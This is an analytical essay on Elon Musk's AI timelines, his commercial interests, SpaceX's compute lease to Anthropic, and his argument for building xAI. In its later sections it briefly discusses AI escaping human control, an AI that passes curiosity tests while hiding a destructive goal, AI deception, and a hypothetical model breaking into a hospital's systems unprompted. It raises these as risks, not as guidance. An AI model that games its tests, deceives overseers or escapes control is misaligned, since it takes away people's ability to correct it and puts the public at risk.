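At an investment conference that November, Musk said Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, 新智元 reports. In September 2026 a user asked him how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Musk is often frank about his current models and optimistic mostly about the next one. In the same exchange, he said that Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not to Opus 5.1, and that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

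### The announcement of superintelligence

In a reply to Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who makes videos about risk, Musk said on November 22, 2026, that superintelligence had "unequivocally" arrived, and added "Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He used the same phrase that day about a new version of Tesla's driving software that he said was 25 times safer, according to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post that reproduces a news story.

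The claim has some support, because a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis is far more capable than any human at one of the hardest things humans do. But superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to excel at nearly everything, and Musk himself forecast in August that AI would not do that even for digital work until the end of 2027. Twelve days before the post, he had conceded that Grok 4.8 was worse than a model from Anthropic. He may have been using "superintelligence" as the government now does, to mean all AI, but AI in that sense has existed for decades.

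If he meant the post literally, the danger he has warned about since 2014 is already here. He does not appear to have announced any new precaution at xAI alongside the post. He was most likely expressing excitement, and it would be a mistake to treat the post as a considered judgement.

### The record on self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts for self-driving Teslas are easier to score because people can see whether a car has a driver. The table lists one forecast of full autonomy from each year between 2015 and 2024 and shows the delay up to January 2026, when Tesla first ran a few robotaxis in Austin, Texas, without a human supervisor in the car.

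| Made in | Forecast | Deadline | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | 97 |
| June 2016 | "Less than two years away from complete autonomy" | June 2018 | 91 |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in "about two years" | May 2019 | 80 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving "next year" | December 2019 | 73 |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis "next year for sure" | December 2020 | 61 |
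| July 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere unaided, "this year" | December 2020 | 61 |
| January 2021 | More reliable than a human driver this year | December 2021 | 49 |
| April 2022 | On a par with humans or better this year | December 2022 | 37 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy this year | December 2023 | 25 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California next year | December 2025 | 1 |

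The average delay is

575 ÷ 10 = 57.5 months,

or about 4.8 years. This is generous to Musk. Tesla still had a safety driver in every robotaxi in California in November 2026, and Texas had registered 1,958 of its robotaxis by December 4, against the million he had promised for 2020. Several of the forecasts were about the cars Tesla sells, whose owners still had to supervise them in September 2026. Counting up to then, the average is about five and a half years.

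On average, Musk expected full autonomy in 15 months, and it took 72.5, nearly five times as long. If his forecast of August 2026 slipped by the same factor, AI would become superhuman at all digital work around the start of 2033, which is still only about six years away.

That calculation is only a rough guide. All ten forecasts concern the same event, so they amount to one large mistake repeated annually, and AI research may not be delayed in the same way. A self-driving car has to be right almost every time. Musk said in 2017 that nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. But a model looking for a proof can fail a thousand times and still be useful if it succeeds once, because a computer can check the answer. This may be why AI proved famous theorems before Teslas could drive safely enough for their owners to sleep. It also suggests that making AI safe will take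 longer than making it brilliant, because safety, like driving, requires very few failures.

Musk is much better at forecasting what his engineers are about to do. In June 2025 he gave dates later that month for opening Tesla's robotaxi service and for the first car to drive itself from the factory to a customer. Tesla met both, though the robotaxis opened with a safety monitor on board. His longer-range forecasts have been taken less seriously, even in court. In 2024 a judge dismissed investors' lawsuit against Tesla over his self-driving timelines, accepting the company's argument that the statements were "puffery", or vague corporate optimism.

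### Musk against the experts

Musk usually predicted AI advances too early, but most experts' predictions now look too late, and by a wider margin. AI Impacts, one of the groups that received a grant from Musk's 2015 gift, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay in 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022.

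In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers forecast a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2047, an earlier date than previously forecast, and a 10% chance by 2027. They typically expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took about three.

Nobody can yet say who was closer on the larger question, because AI still cannot do every task. But if Musk names one year and the experts a later one, Musk will have been closer if the event comes before the midpoint between them. For his 2020 forecast and the 2016 survey, the midpoint is

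(2025 + 2061) ÷ 2 = 2043.

For his April 2024 forecast and the 2023 survey it is 2036. On present progress he will probably beat the experts on both.

This comparison makes Musk's forecasts look somewhat better than they are. The surveys set a higher bar, since "every task" includes plumbing, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked a nearly identical question, when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are also a tougher comparison than the average researcher. They expected general AI in the early 2030s when Musk made his 2024 forecast, so his will prove more accurate only if it arrives by about 2029. His 2022 forecast of AGI by 2029 gave the same year that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had named two decades earlier in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

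### The bets he did not take

After the 2022 forecast, Gary Marcus offered Musk a bet of $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Vivek Wadhwa, a writer on technology, matched it, and others raised the pool to $500,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things:

1. watch a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
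3. work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
5. turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk did not respond to the offer of a bet, which he would probably have won. AI can now answer detailed questions about films and novels and turn proofs into checkable code. It also writes very long programs, though "bug-free" ones are hard for anyone to write. Cooking is the only task clearly beyond it, and three years remain before the deadline.

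Musk would have lost the bet that Marcus offered in April 2024. Marcus put up $1 million that AI would not surpass the smartest individual people by the end of 2025, and Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised it to $10 million. They would have needed only one counterexample to win. Some that Marcus suggested, such as babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, were not fair tests of a forecast about intelligence, but others were, including mastering almost any new video game within hours. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply. A prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers gave a 93% chance that Musk would not take it. Marcus says he offered another $1 million bet on the forecast for 2027 and again got no answer.

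Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the $500,000 bet if he believed his 2022 forecast, and otherwise admit it was an off-the-cuff hunch. But he had little reason to accept even if he was sure, because the money means nothing to him, losing would have been embarrassing, and he expects AI to make money irrelevant. His silence is therefore weak evidence about what he believes, though it does suggest that he has little interest in having anyone score his forecasts.

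Musk could announce in a single post that his latest forecast should be judged on the terms of a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet is about ten tasks that AI may or may not manage by the end of 2027, which is also the deadline for Musk's forecast. Marcus writes in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that the judges may take months to decide and consult whomever they like. They are to ask whether a task is feasible for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI does not fail merely because no company tried.

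### What the dates mean for the warnings

Musk deserves credit for the direction of his forecasts. Replying to the 2014 comment in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, Reese wrote that the kind of AI people see in films was "a century or more away". Anyone who planned on that basis would have been badly unprepared for 2026. In 2017, Musk advised the state governors to set up a regulator before a disaster, and that advice did not depend on his exact dates. A regulator founded that year would have had nine years to learn about AI before the hacks of 2026.

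But inaccurate dates do harm. An official who hears in 2014 that something seriously dangerous is five years away, and sees nothing of the kind by 2019, has a reason to ignore the next warning. Musk wrote in the Edge comment that he was not "crying wolf", but missed dates can still lead people to ignore a later warning that is correct, as the villagers do in the fable.

Short timelines also make Musk's decision to build AI more consequential. They support the decision in one respect, because someone who expects superintelligence in five years has little time to persuade governments and may think it better to have his own company. But they also leave a new company less time to learn to be careful, and they make any acceleration more harmful. If one more competitor brings superintelligence forward by three months, that removes 5% of a five-year wait, but almost a fifth of the 16 months that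 Musk allowed in August 2026.

If Musk believes that forecast, xAI has about a year to develop the tests for sabotage and resistance to shutdown that were missing from its report on Grok 4.6, and he should be treating them as an emergency. If he thinks the real date is well into the 2030s, xAI has more time, but governments do too, so he has less excuse for having given up on persuading them.

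## Whether the warnings serve his commercial interests

A forecast that superintelligence is near may frighten governments into acting, but it may also persuade investors to buy shares in a company building it. Musk's warnings could likewise serve his commercial interests, because he has owned an AI company, xAI, since 2023, and some of his warnings would hurt its competitors if people acted on them.

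OpenAI has pressed the charge of commercial motive the hardest. During the 2026 trial, OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and their co-defendant Microsoft argued that Musk had really sued to give xAI an advantage, Bloomberg reported. Altman had said in February 2025 that Musk was probably trying to slow OpenAI down with his offer for its assets. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had accused Musk in 2024 of suing because he could not innovate. All of them stood to lose if Musk won, so they also had a commercial interest in the dispute.

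A critic can accept that Musk believes everything he says about AI and still suspect that he says it more loudly, or about different companies, when it suits him. The remedy he favours is AI that seeks the truth, which he argues will be safe. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June share sale, lists a "Truth-Seeking AI Model" among the company's strengths, so anyone who accepts his theory of safety has a reason to prefer Grok.

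### Three predictions

The charge is too vague to test until it rules something out. If commercial interest drives Musk's warnings, they should:

1. grow louder when he is behind and would gain from a delay;
2. fall on his rivals and spare his own companies;
3. soften when a rival becomes his customer.

A match between Musk's warnings and his commercial interests is weak evidence of a commercial motive if a sincere man would have done the same. Comparing Musk with people who share his fears but own no AI company helps test this. If their tone changed when his did, the change can be explained without his commercial interests.

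Some critics add that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds impressive. That may be true, but a critic who treats Musk's warnings about rivals as sabotage and his warnings about his own products as advertising has a theory that no evidence could refute.

### Before he had a frontier laboratory

From 2014 to 2018 Musk had a financial stake in AI but no company that sold frontier models. Tesla used AI in its cars, he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, and OpenAI was a non-profit. His warnings did little for any of these and were awkward for Tesla, since Zuckerberg and Pinker cited its cars when arguing against him.

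Musk's public warnings began in June 2014, five months after Google bought DeepMind, which he had tried to buy himself. Resentment could help explain the timing, but it is not a commercial interest, and he was already worried about AI when he invested in DeepMind before the sale.

The charge fits Musk's warnings from 2016 onward somewhat better. OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers when he hinted at the Code Conference that one company frightened him, and Neuralink gave him a financial stake in the remedy he proposed. He also exempted Tesla from his warnings by distinguishing narrow AI from general AI, a distinction that was convenient for him but also correct.

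### The alarm of 2023

Musk raised the alarm again in 2023, just as he was starting xAI, which is what the first prediction would lead us to expect. A pause would have helped him. xAI needed about 17 months after the pause letter to match GPT-4, so if the leaders had stood still for six of them, he could have closed up to

6 ÷ 17 ≈ 35%

of the gap. The real gain would have been smaller, because the letter left its targets free to buy chips and improve their existing products.

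But Musk says he expected nobody to pause. If that is true, he did not expect to gain from a pause. He was about to recruit OpenAI's engineers, though, and the letter could still have helped him do so by making the company look reckless.

People without a competing laboratory also became more alarmed at the time. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio signed the same letter as Musk. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given everyone a new reason to worry, so the timing of Musk's alarm is poor evidence of a commercial motive. His silence about his own plans is better evidence, because a signatory concerned only with safety had no obvious reason to hide them.

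### Suing a competitor

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, when xAI was already competing with it. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a more ordinary company. Bloomberg called the case an existential threat to OpenAI, which was considering a share sale that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. Whatever Musk's reasons, a win for him would have badly damaged one of xAI's main competitors.

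Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's non-profit arm instead of to himself. This is a good answer to the claim that he sued for money, but not to the charge that he sued to compete, because xAI would have gained from the upheaval at OpenAI even if he had received nothing.

Musk complained to Altman about a "bait and switch" at OpenAI in October 2022, five months before he founded xAI. At the trial, his lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Microsoft's $13 billion investment between 2019 and 2023 had let OpenAI's leaders enrich themselves while they neglected safety and kept their technology closed. A donor such as Musk could reasonably be angry about that.

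The delay that lost Musk the case looks bad for him, because he went to court only after he had a competing product. He may have been waiting to see how large Microsoft's role would become. It is also hard to accept him as a champion of safety in this dispute, since outside reviewers rate xAI's precautions well below OpenAI's.

The lawsuit was clearly likely to help xAI compete, and that was probably part of Musk's motive. This does not make his grievance false, and it is very weak evidence about whether he fears extinction.

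### Anthropic becomes a tenant

Musk's dealings with Anthropic are the best test of the third prediction, because a rival became his customer within a few months.

| Date | What Musk said about Anthropic | Business between them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Winning was "never in the set of possible outcomes" | No known contract |
| February 2026 | "Evil", "misanthropic" and hostile to Western civilization | No known contract |
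| May 2026 | Its team impressed him | It rents computing power from SpaceX |
| July 2026 | "I was clearly wrong"; it leads in AI | Customer |
| September 2026 | "Dario is right" | Customer |
| November 2026 | Its new model is a masterpiece; he also mocks its fears | SpaceX's biggest customer |

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre where xAI had trained Grok. In posts quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Musk said he had spent a lot of time with Anthropic's senior staff the week before to understand how they made sure that their model, Claude, was "good for humanity", and was impressed. He said that after that he was "ok" with the lease, since xAI had already moved its training to the larger Colossus 2. He also wrote that "nobody set off my evil detector" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called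 Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*).

The deal had an obvious business reason. An analyst told Roytburg that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year and could not fill Colossus 1, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion and was short of chips. Hajdari notes in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that xAI had lost $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million in the quarter that ended in September 2025. SpaceX also needed a famous AI customer to show investors because it was about to sell shares. It went public on June 12, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026).

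Musk's own explanation is possible. People do change their minds after meeting those they have insulted, and few companies ask whether a customer is good for humanity. But he named no test or practice that had reassured him. He had objected to Anthropic's values in February, and there is no sign that they had changed by May. A week of meetings is also a short time to assess a company he had considered evil, especially when a large contract depended on the result.

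This reversal is fairly strong evidence that money affects how Musk talks about rivals. It is much weaker evidence about his fear of extinction, because his February insults were mainly about ideology and he wasn't claiming that Claude would kill everyone.

### The right to take the computers back

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX kept the right to take back the leased computing power if Claude acted in ways that "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition. Hajdari pointed out that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract or defined the harm, so the decision might be Musk's alone. Willison called it a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

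SpaceX described the agreements to investors on June 1 without mentioning any such right. It said either side can end them on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and that SpaceX can reassign the capacity to its own projects if it needs to. According to capefearadvisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, had asked on May 29 whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreement itself. Publishing the contract would show whether Musk's condition exists, but nobody seems to have confirmed it since.

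Musk hardly needs a special clause to end the lease, because he can already end it for any reason with 90 days' notice. The clause would matter only if it let him end the lease sooner, which anyone would want if an AI were harming humanity.

His later remarks make the condition look less serious. On May 28 he called the deal a 180-day lease and promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but said that SpaceX might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic* (2026). His reason this time was his companies' needs. In July, when an X user suggested that he could "kill" Anthropic, Musk replied that he "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", as *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026) reported. He was probably thinking of ordinary competition, but using the condition for its stated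 purpose would mean deliberately hurting Anthropic's operations.

### What the lease is worth

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper start in May and June, for about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total for the three years. In a full year the payments come to

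$1.25 billion × 12 = $15 billion,

or about 80% of SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. This is more than twice the $6.4 billion that its AI business lost that year. By November, Anthropic's own filings put its possible spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), though that is a ceiling, and the companies can reduce or cancel the agreements under certain conditions.

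The lease matters for safety whatever Musk thinks of Anthropic's values, because he considers Anthropic the leader in AI and is renting it the machines it needs to go faster. Someone who expected dangerous AI to be built anyway might reasonably prefer the most careful developer to have the chips, but that reason applies less well to Musk's next customer, Google. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 chips, capefearadvisors reported. Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared what Google would do with AI, and he does not seem to have explained publicly why he is now willing to supply it.

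In November, Musk again mocked Anthropic, by then SpaceX's biggest customer, with a sarcastic remark about the possibility that it would create the superintelligence it fears, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). The joke also applies to Musk, who is building the technology he warns about. It counts against the third prediction, since a man who spoke only for money would not ridicule a customer who pays him $1.25 billion a month and can leave on 90 days' notice. He may have felt safe because Anthropic could not easily replace so many chips. Still, money seems to have softened his tone without controlling what he said.

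### What SpaceX told investors about AI

American companies that sell shares must tell investors what could go wrong. SpaceX summarized its main risks in 25 points, including launch failures, space debris and shortages of water for its data centres. One concerns AI regulation, but none concerns AI that escapes human control or kills large numbers of people. Musk had testified five weeks earlier that AI "could kill us all".

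The longer discussion of risks does mention "AI deception" and criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. SpaceX also warns that people may come to see AI as "significantly disruptive to society", but the harm it describes is to its own business, because governments might then restrict or prohibit AI. It cites AI laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and warns that restrictions could raise its costs and "delay or halt" new systems.

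Lawyers write these passages largely to protect a company from lawsuits by investors who lose money. They had little reason to cover extinction, because no one would survive to sue. But many people could sue over a smaller disaster, such as a Grok model breaking into a hospital's computers without being told to, so it is odd that the summary doesn't mention loss of control.

Before the share sale, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety groups warned investors of "unpriced risks" from xAI in a letter described in *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI's Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX's IPO*. They acknowledged that the company had recently made some improvements. If they are right, a more cautious xAI would be a better investment, and Musk has some commercial reason to favor safety.

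Most of Musk's commercial interests favour building more AI, however. SpaceX estimated that it could compete for markets worth $28.5 trillion, of which AI accounts for $26.5 trillion. About 302 million of Musk's shares become fully his only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres away from Earth with 100 terawatts of computing power a year. That is roughly 100,000 times the gigawatt that its two Colossus sites provided.

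In 2023, widespread alarm about AI would have hurt OpenAI far more than xAI, which had nothing to sell. By June 2026, it could hurt SpaceX's share price and lead to the laws its lawyers were worried about. If commercial interest governed what Musk said, he should have become more reassuring, and in July he did, telling The Economist that he had decided to enjoy the ride. But in September he supported a slowdown, and in December he was still saying that superintelligence might kill nearly everyone. These statements required little sacrifice, but they were poor advertising for an AI company.

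### Evidence that interest does not explain

Musk's earliest warnings are the hardest to explain by commercial interest. He was worried in private by 2012 or 2013 and in public by 2014, when no AI company of his stood to gain. His 2016 email about DeepMind and his December 2018 email to OpenAI's leaders, sent after he had left the board, were both private.

From his years as a competitor, the best evidence is his support for SB 1047, which would almost certainly have bound xAI.

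Musk's warnings also cover the kinds of products his own companies make. When he told Senator Cruz that killer robots might annihilate humanity, Tesla was developing its humanoid robot, Optimus, and at the launch of Grok 4 he called the progress of AI "a little terrifying". But he rarely names a specific fault in Grok or Optimus that should delay it. He is much more specific about his rivals, so the second prediction is partly right.

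### How a warning can be self-serving and true

A company that makes smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. But house fires do kill people, and anyone who doubts the company can look up the number of deaths. The company's motive is a reason to check its claims against other sources, but not to believe the opposite.

The reasons to worry about AI barely depend on Musk's warnings, whether or not those warnings serve his commercial interests. Turing and Good described the danger of superintelligence before he was born, and Hinton and Bengio take it seriously though neither owns a competitor to OpenAI.

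Musk's motives matter more for judging his proposed remedy than for judging his warning. Researchers with no AI products to sell widely agree that superintelligence might escape control, but far fewer of them think the best protection is a truth-seeking model of the kind he sells. That claim therefore needs better evidence than his word.

Musk's commercial interests matter most where the public has only his word. When he vouched for Anthropic in May, he published nothing that outsiders could check, and he was about to earn billions of dollars from the company. Anthropic may well be careful, but his endorsement and his insults in February are weak evidence either way.

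## Explanations of the contradiction

Commercial interest is one explanation of why Musk builds the technology he fears, but it isn't the one he gives. He defends xAI with the argument for entry, which Altman had put to him in 2015. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever Musk does.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape what follows.
3. xAI would build it more safely than the others.
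4. xAI does not add more risk by joining the race than it removes.

If all four are true, founding xAI made a catastrophe less likely. Musk has often said that AI is coming and that it matters who wins. His case for xAI's safety rests on a theory about curious machines, and he has said very little about whether his company makes the race more dangerous.

### Somebody will build it anyway

Two days after announcing xAI, Musk said in a Twitter talk that AGI looked like it was going to happen, which left "two choices, either be a spectator or a participant" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). He added that he had been reluctant to enter the field because he worried about the power of a superintelligence.

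One objection is that AI is inevitable only because the people building it keep saying so. Yoshua Bengio told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly wrote, in a comment about Musk that thezvi quotes, that people can still "do the obvious thing" and call for an international ban on superintelligence.

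Musk can reply that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have carried on without xAI, which is all the premise requires. Even Bengio doubts that governments will regulate in time. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, Bengio (2026) recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Bengio tells the story as a warning, but it also supports Musk's pessimism.

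However, "whatever Musk does" covers much more than declining to found a company. He has 240 million followers on X, and The Economist credits his money and influence with helping to return Trump to power. He does not seem to have put comparable effort into a treaty on AI. Such an effort might well have failed, but he can't know that. The premise also concerns only whether AI arrives, not when, and a few extra years could matter a great deal for safety.

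### Being first matters

Musk gave one of his two versions of this premise in the 2023 talk, when he said that nobody should want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". For that purpose, xAI only has to be strong enough to stop anyone else from having a monopoly. Preventing a monopoly was also Musk's reason for founding OpenAI, but by July 2023 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing, so the world needed another counterweight much less than it had in 2015.

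In the other version, the winner decides what superintelligence will be like. Whether it can do so depends on how long its lead lasts. John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe who interviewed Musk in February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, observed that the leading developers are closer to each other than they are to the best of two years before. If several companies reach superintelligence within a few months, none of them may get to shape the future alone. The best reply is Bostrom's argument that an AI able to improve itself might turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody could close, though nobody knows which view is right.

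Musk could have tried to influence AI's development without building a frontier laboratory, despite his claim that a spectator "can't do much to influence the outcome." Bengio has no such laboratory, yet he addressed the Security Council. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for five days of computing. Musk could have funded a dozen such projects.

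### xAI would build it more safely

In March 2023 Musk told Isaacson that he needed to focus on making AI safe, and that this was why he was starting an AI company. His plan was to make the AI "maximally curious" and devoted to the truth. He argued that a smarter AI of this kind would be less likely to wipe out humanity, as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. He gave a fuller version to Patel, which runs roughly as follows:

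1. xAI gives its model the purpose of understanding the universe.
2. An AI with false beliefs can't understand the universe, so this one will seek the truth.
3. It will be curious about everything, including how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks.
4. By killing everyone it would gain only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and it would lose everything it could have learned from people.
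5. So it will keep humanity alive.

The comparison of gains and losses is the most original part of Musk's argument. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would want all the resources it could get, and Musk answers that a machine with the whole solar system to use would give up little by sparing people. But even a small sacrifice needs a reason. The AI would have to find humanity more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter, not just more interesting than rocks. When Patel raised this, Musk said that many identical robots would be dull, but thezvi pointed out that the AI could make the robots different.

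Patel also asked about the scientists who discovered real physics while working for Hitler and Stalin. Musk answered that people stuck in a system will do physics within it and may not believe in it. That may be a fair defence of some of the scientists, but it concedes Patel's point, because respect for physical truth did not determine what their work was for.

It is also unclear how xAI could make a model value truth, since developers can only reward behaviour. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons, but has actually learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it destroys the solar system, because an empty one is the easiest to know completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make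 the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that an AI that did value truth above all would still be lethal, because happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

Musk answered Patel by saying that "reality is the best verifier". If an AI designs a rocket engine, the engine either works or blows up. This would teach a model to be right about engines but, as Patel pointed out, not to be honest with people about what it had done. Musk replied that humans fool each other all the time.

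Musk called his plan "the best thing I can think of" and said that trying was better than not trying, but he did not claim certainty. He also reasonably asked whose morality developers should program into an AI if they don't program in the truth, and Alexander shares his unease about companies building their own values into AI. The argument for building xAI requires only that Musk's method be better than his rivals'.

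Even by that standard, the plan has a serious disadvantage, because an AI whose deepest goal is curiosity need not obey its owner. Alexander notes that if an AI follows orders, its owner can order it to be curious, and can order it to stop if it starts dissecting people. Musk would say that no order will restrain a superintelligence anyway. But a developer could still use orders to restrain the many weaker systems that come first, and learn from its mistakes.

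xAI has not made up for this with more careful work. Outside reviewers rate its precautions well below those of the leading companies. thezvi reports that its safety team had left by early 2026, and that Musk responded by calling such teams powerless and useful only for reassuring outsiders. Musk said that safety was everyone's job at xAI. But he also told Patel that the company was building "debuggers" to trace a model's mistakes or deceptions to their source, and he praised Anthropic's research of this kind. When Patel asked why he had not yet expanded this work a hundredfold, Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, then broke off and explained at length why he preferred the word "engineer" to "researcher".

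Even a careful founder would struggle to run a frontier AI company safely. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He also argues that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Musk's best reply is that he controls SpaceX's votes and can therefore accept falling behind, but so far he has used that control to try to catch up.

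### Joining the race does little harm

Musk has not defended this premise in detail, and he has undermined it by admitting that he sped up AI when he founded OpenAI. A new competitor can push other companies to spend less time on testing, bid up the price of researchers and chips, and give each company another rival to cite when it refuses to slow down.

In Musk's defence, each new entrant probably speeds up the race less than the one before. OpenAI was Google's first serious challenger. By the time xAI arrived, the existing companies were already racing each other, and xAI had no product for another four months, so its entry may not have made any of them move faster.

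That defence works only while xAI is far behind its rivals, and in that position it can't do much good either. The closer it comes to winning, the more likely it is to build the first superintelligence and to frighten its rivals into hurrying. SpaceX now also rents enormous amounts of computing power to Anthropic and Google, so Musk is helping two of the leaders go faster even when Grok trails them.

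### What Musk told Cursor's staff

In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion. On the day SpaceX announced that the deal was complete, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI business had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'* notes that the article relied on five anonymous insiders. The article also said that Musk expected AI to become too advanced for humanity to control and therefore thought SpaceX had to, in the reporters' words, "build the technology before other companies did".

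In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) objected that if nobody will be able to control AI, it makes no difference who builds it first. He compared Musk to a man who expects nuclear war to kill everyone and concludes that he should build the biggest bomb. He also noted that Musk had not said his company would be safer than the others.

The remark makes more sense alongside the Patel interview, and it doesn't refute the argument for entering the field. Musk said in the interview that it would be foolish to expect humans to keep control of something vastly more intelligent, but that its makers could try to give it the right values. Parents don't control their adult children, but it still matters who raised them. If superintelligence is like that, its first developer could influence the future without controlling it, and a man who trusted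 his own values would want to be that developer.

Musk's argument for building xAI is harder to defend if people will lose control of AI, because they couldn't then correct a mistake in its values. The first developer would have to get those values right the first time. That is a reason to go slowly, but Musk was telling programmers to hurry. The argument would also depend much more on his theory of curiosity, which he presented as a hopeful guess.

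The remark also weakens his oldest reason for entering the field. Musk helped found OpenAI because he was afraid that Larry Page or Demis Hassabis would control superintelligence. If nobody can control it, neither of them could use it to become a dictator, and Musk should fear their carelessness instead. If carefulness is the standard, xAI is hard to recommend. According to Gizmodo, he praised Anthropic in the same talk. If Anthropic would otherwise build superintelligence first, xAI has to be safer than Anthropic to improve matters, rather than safer than the Google he worried about in 2015.

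A second-hand account of a pep talk is limited evidence. The audience had just changed employers and already knew why SpaceX had bought their company. Musk may have said more about safety than the insiders remembered or the reporters printed.

### A worked example

Suppose that without xAI the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the top of Musk's range. If xAI enters, it has a 15% chance of building superintelligence first, and because it is careful the risk in that case is only 10%. In the other 85% of cases somebody else wins, and the extra competition has raised the risk to 22%. The total is

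0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 22% = 1.5% + 18.7% = 20.2%.

xAI's greater care saves 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 percentage points, and the extra racing costs 0.85 × 2 = 1.7. Entry has therefore made things worse by 0.2 points, or 16 million deaths in expectation, even though xAI is twice as safe as its rivals.

In general, let *q* be the chance that xAI comes first, *s* the number of points by which it is safer than the others, and *d* the number of points that racing adds when somebody else wins. Entry reduces the total risk if

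*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *d*.

Small changes to the example's numbers can reverse its answer. If the other numbers stay the same, entry breaks even when racing adds about 1.76 percentage points instead of 2, when xAI's chance of coming first is about 16.7% instead of 15%, or when its own risk is about 8.7% instead of 10%.

| Assumption changed | Total risk with entry |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Racing adds 1 point | 19.35% |
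| Racing adds 3 points | 21.05% |
| xAI's own risk is 5% | 19.45% |
| xAI's own risk is 20%, no safer than its rivals | 21.7% |
| xAI has a 40% chance of coming first | 17.2% |

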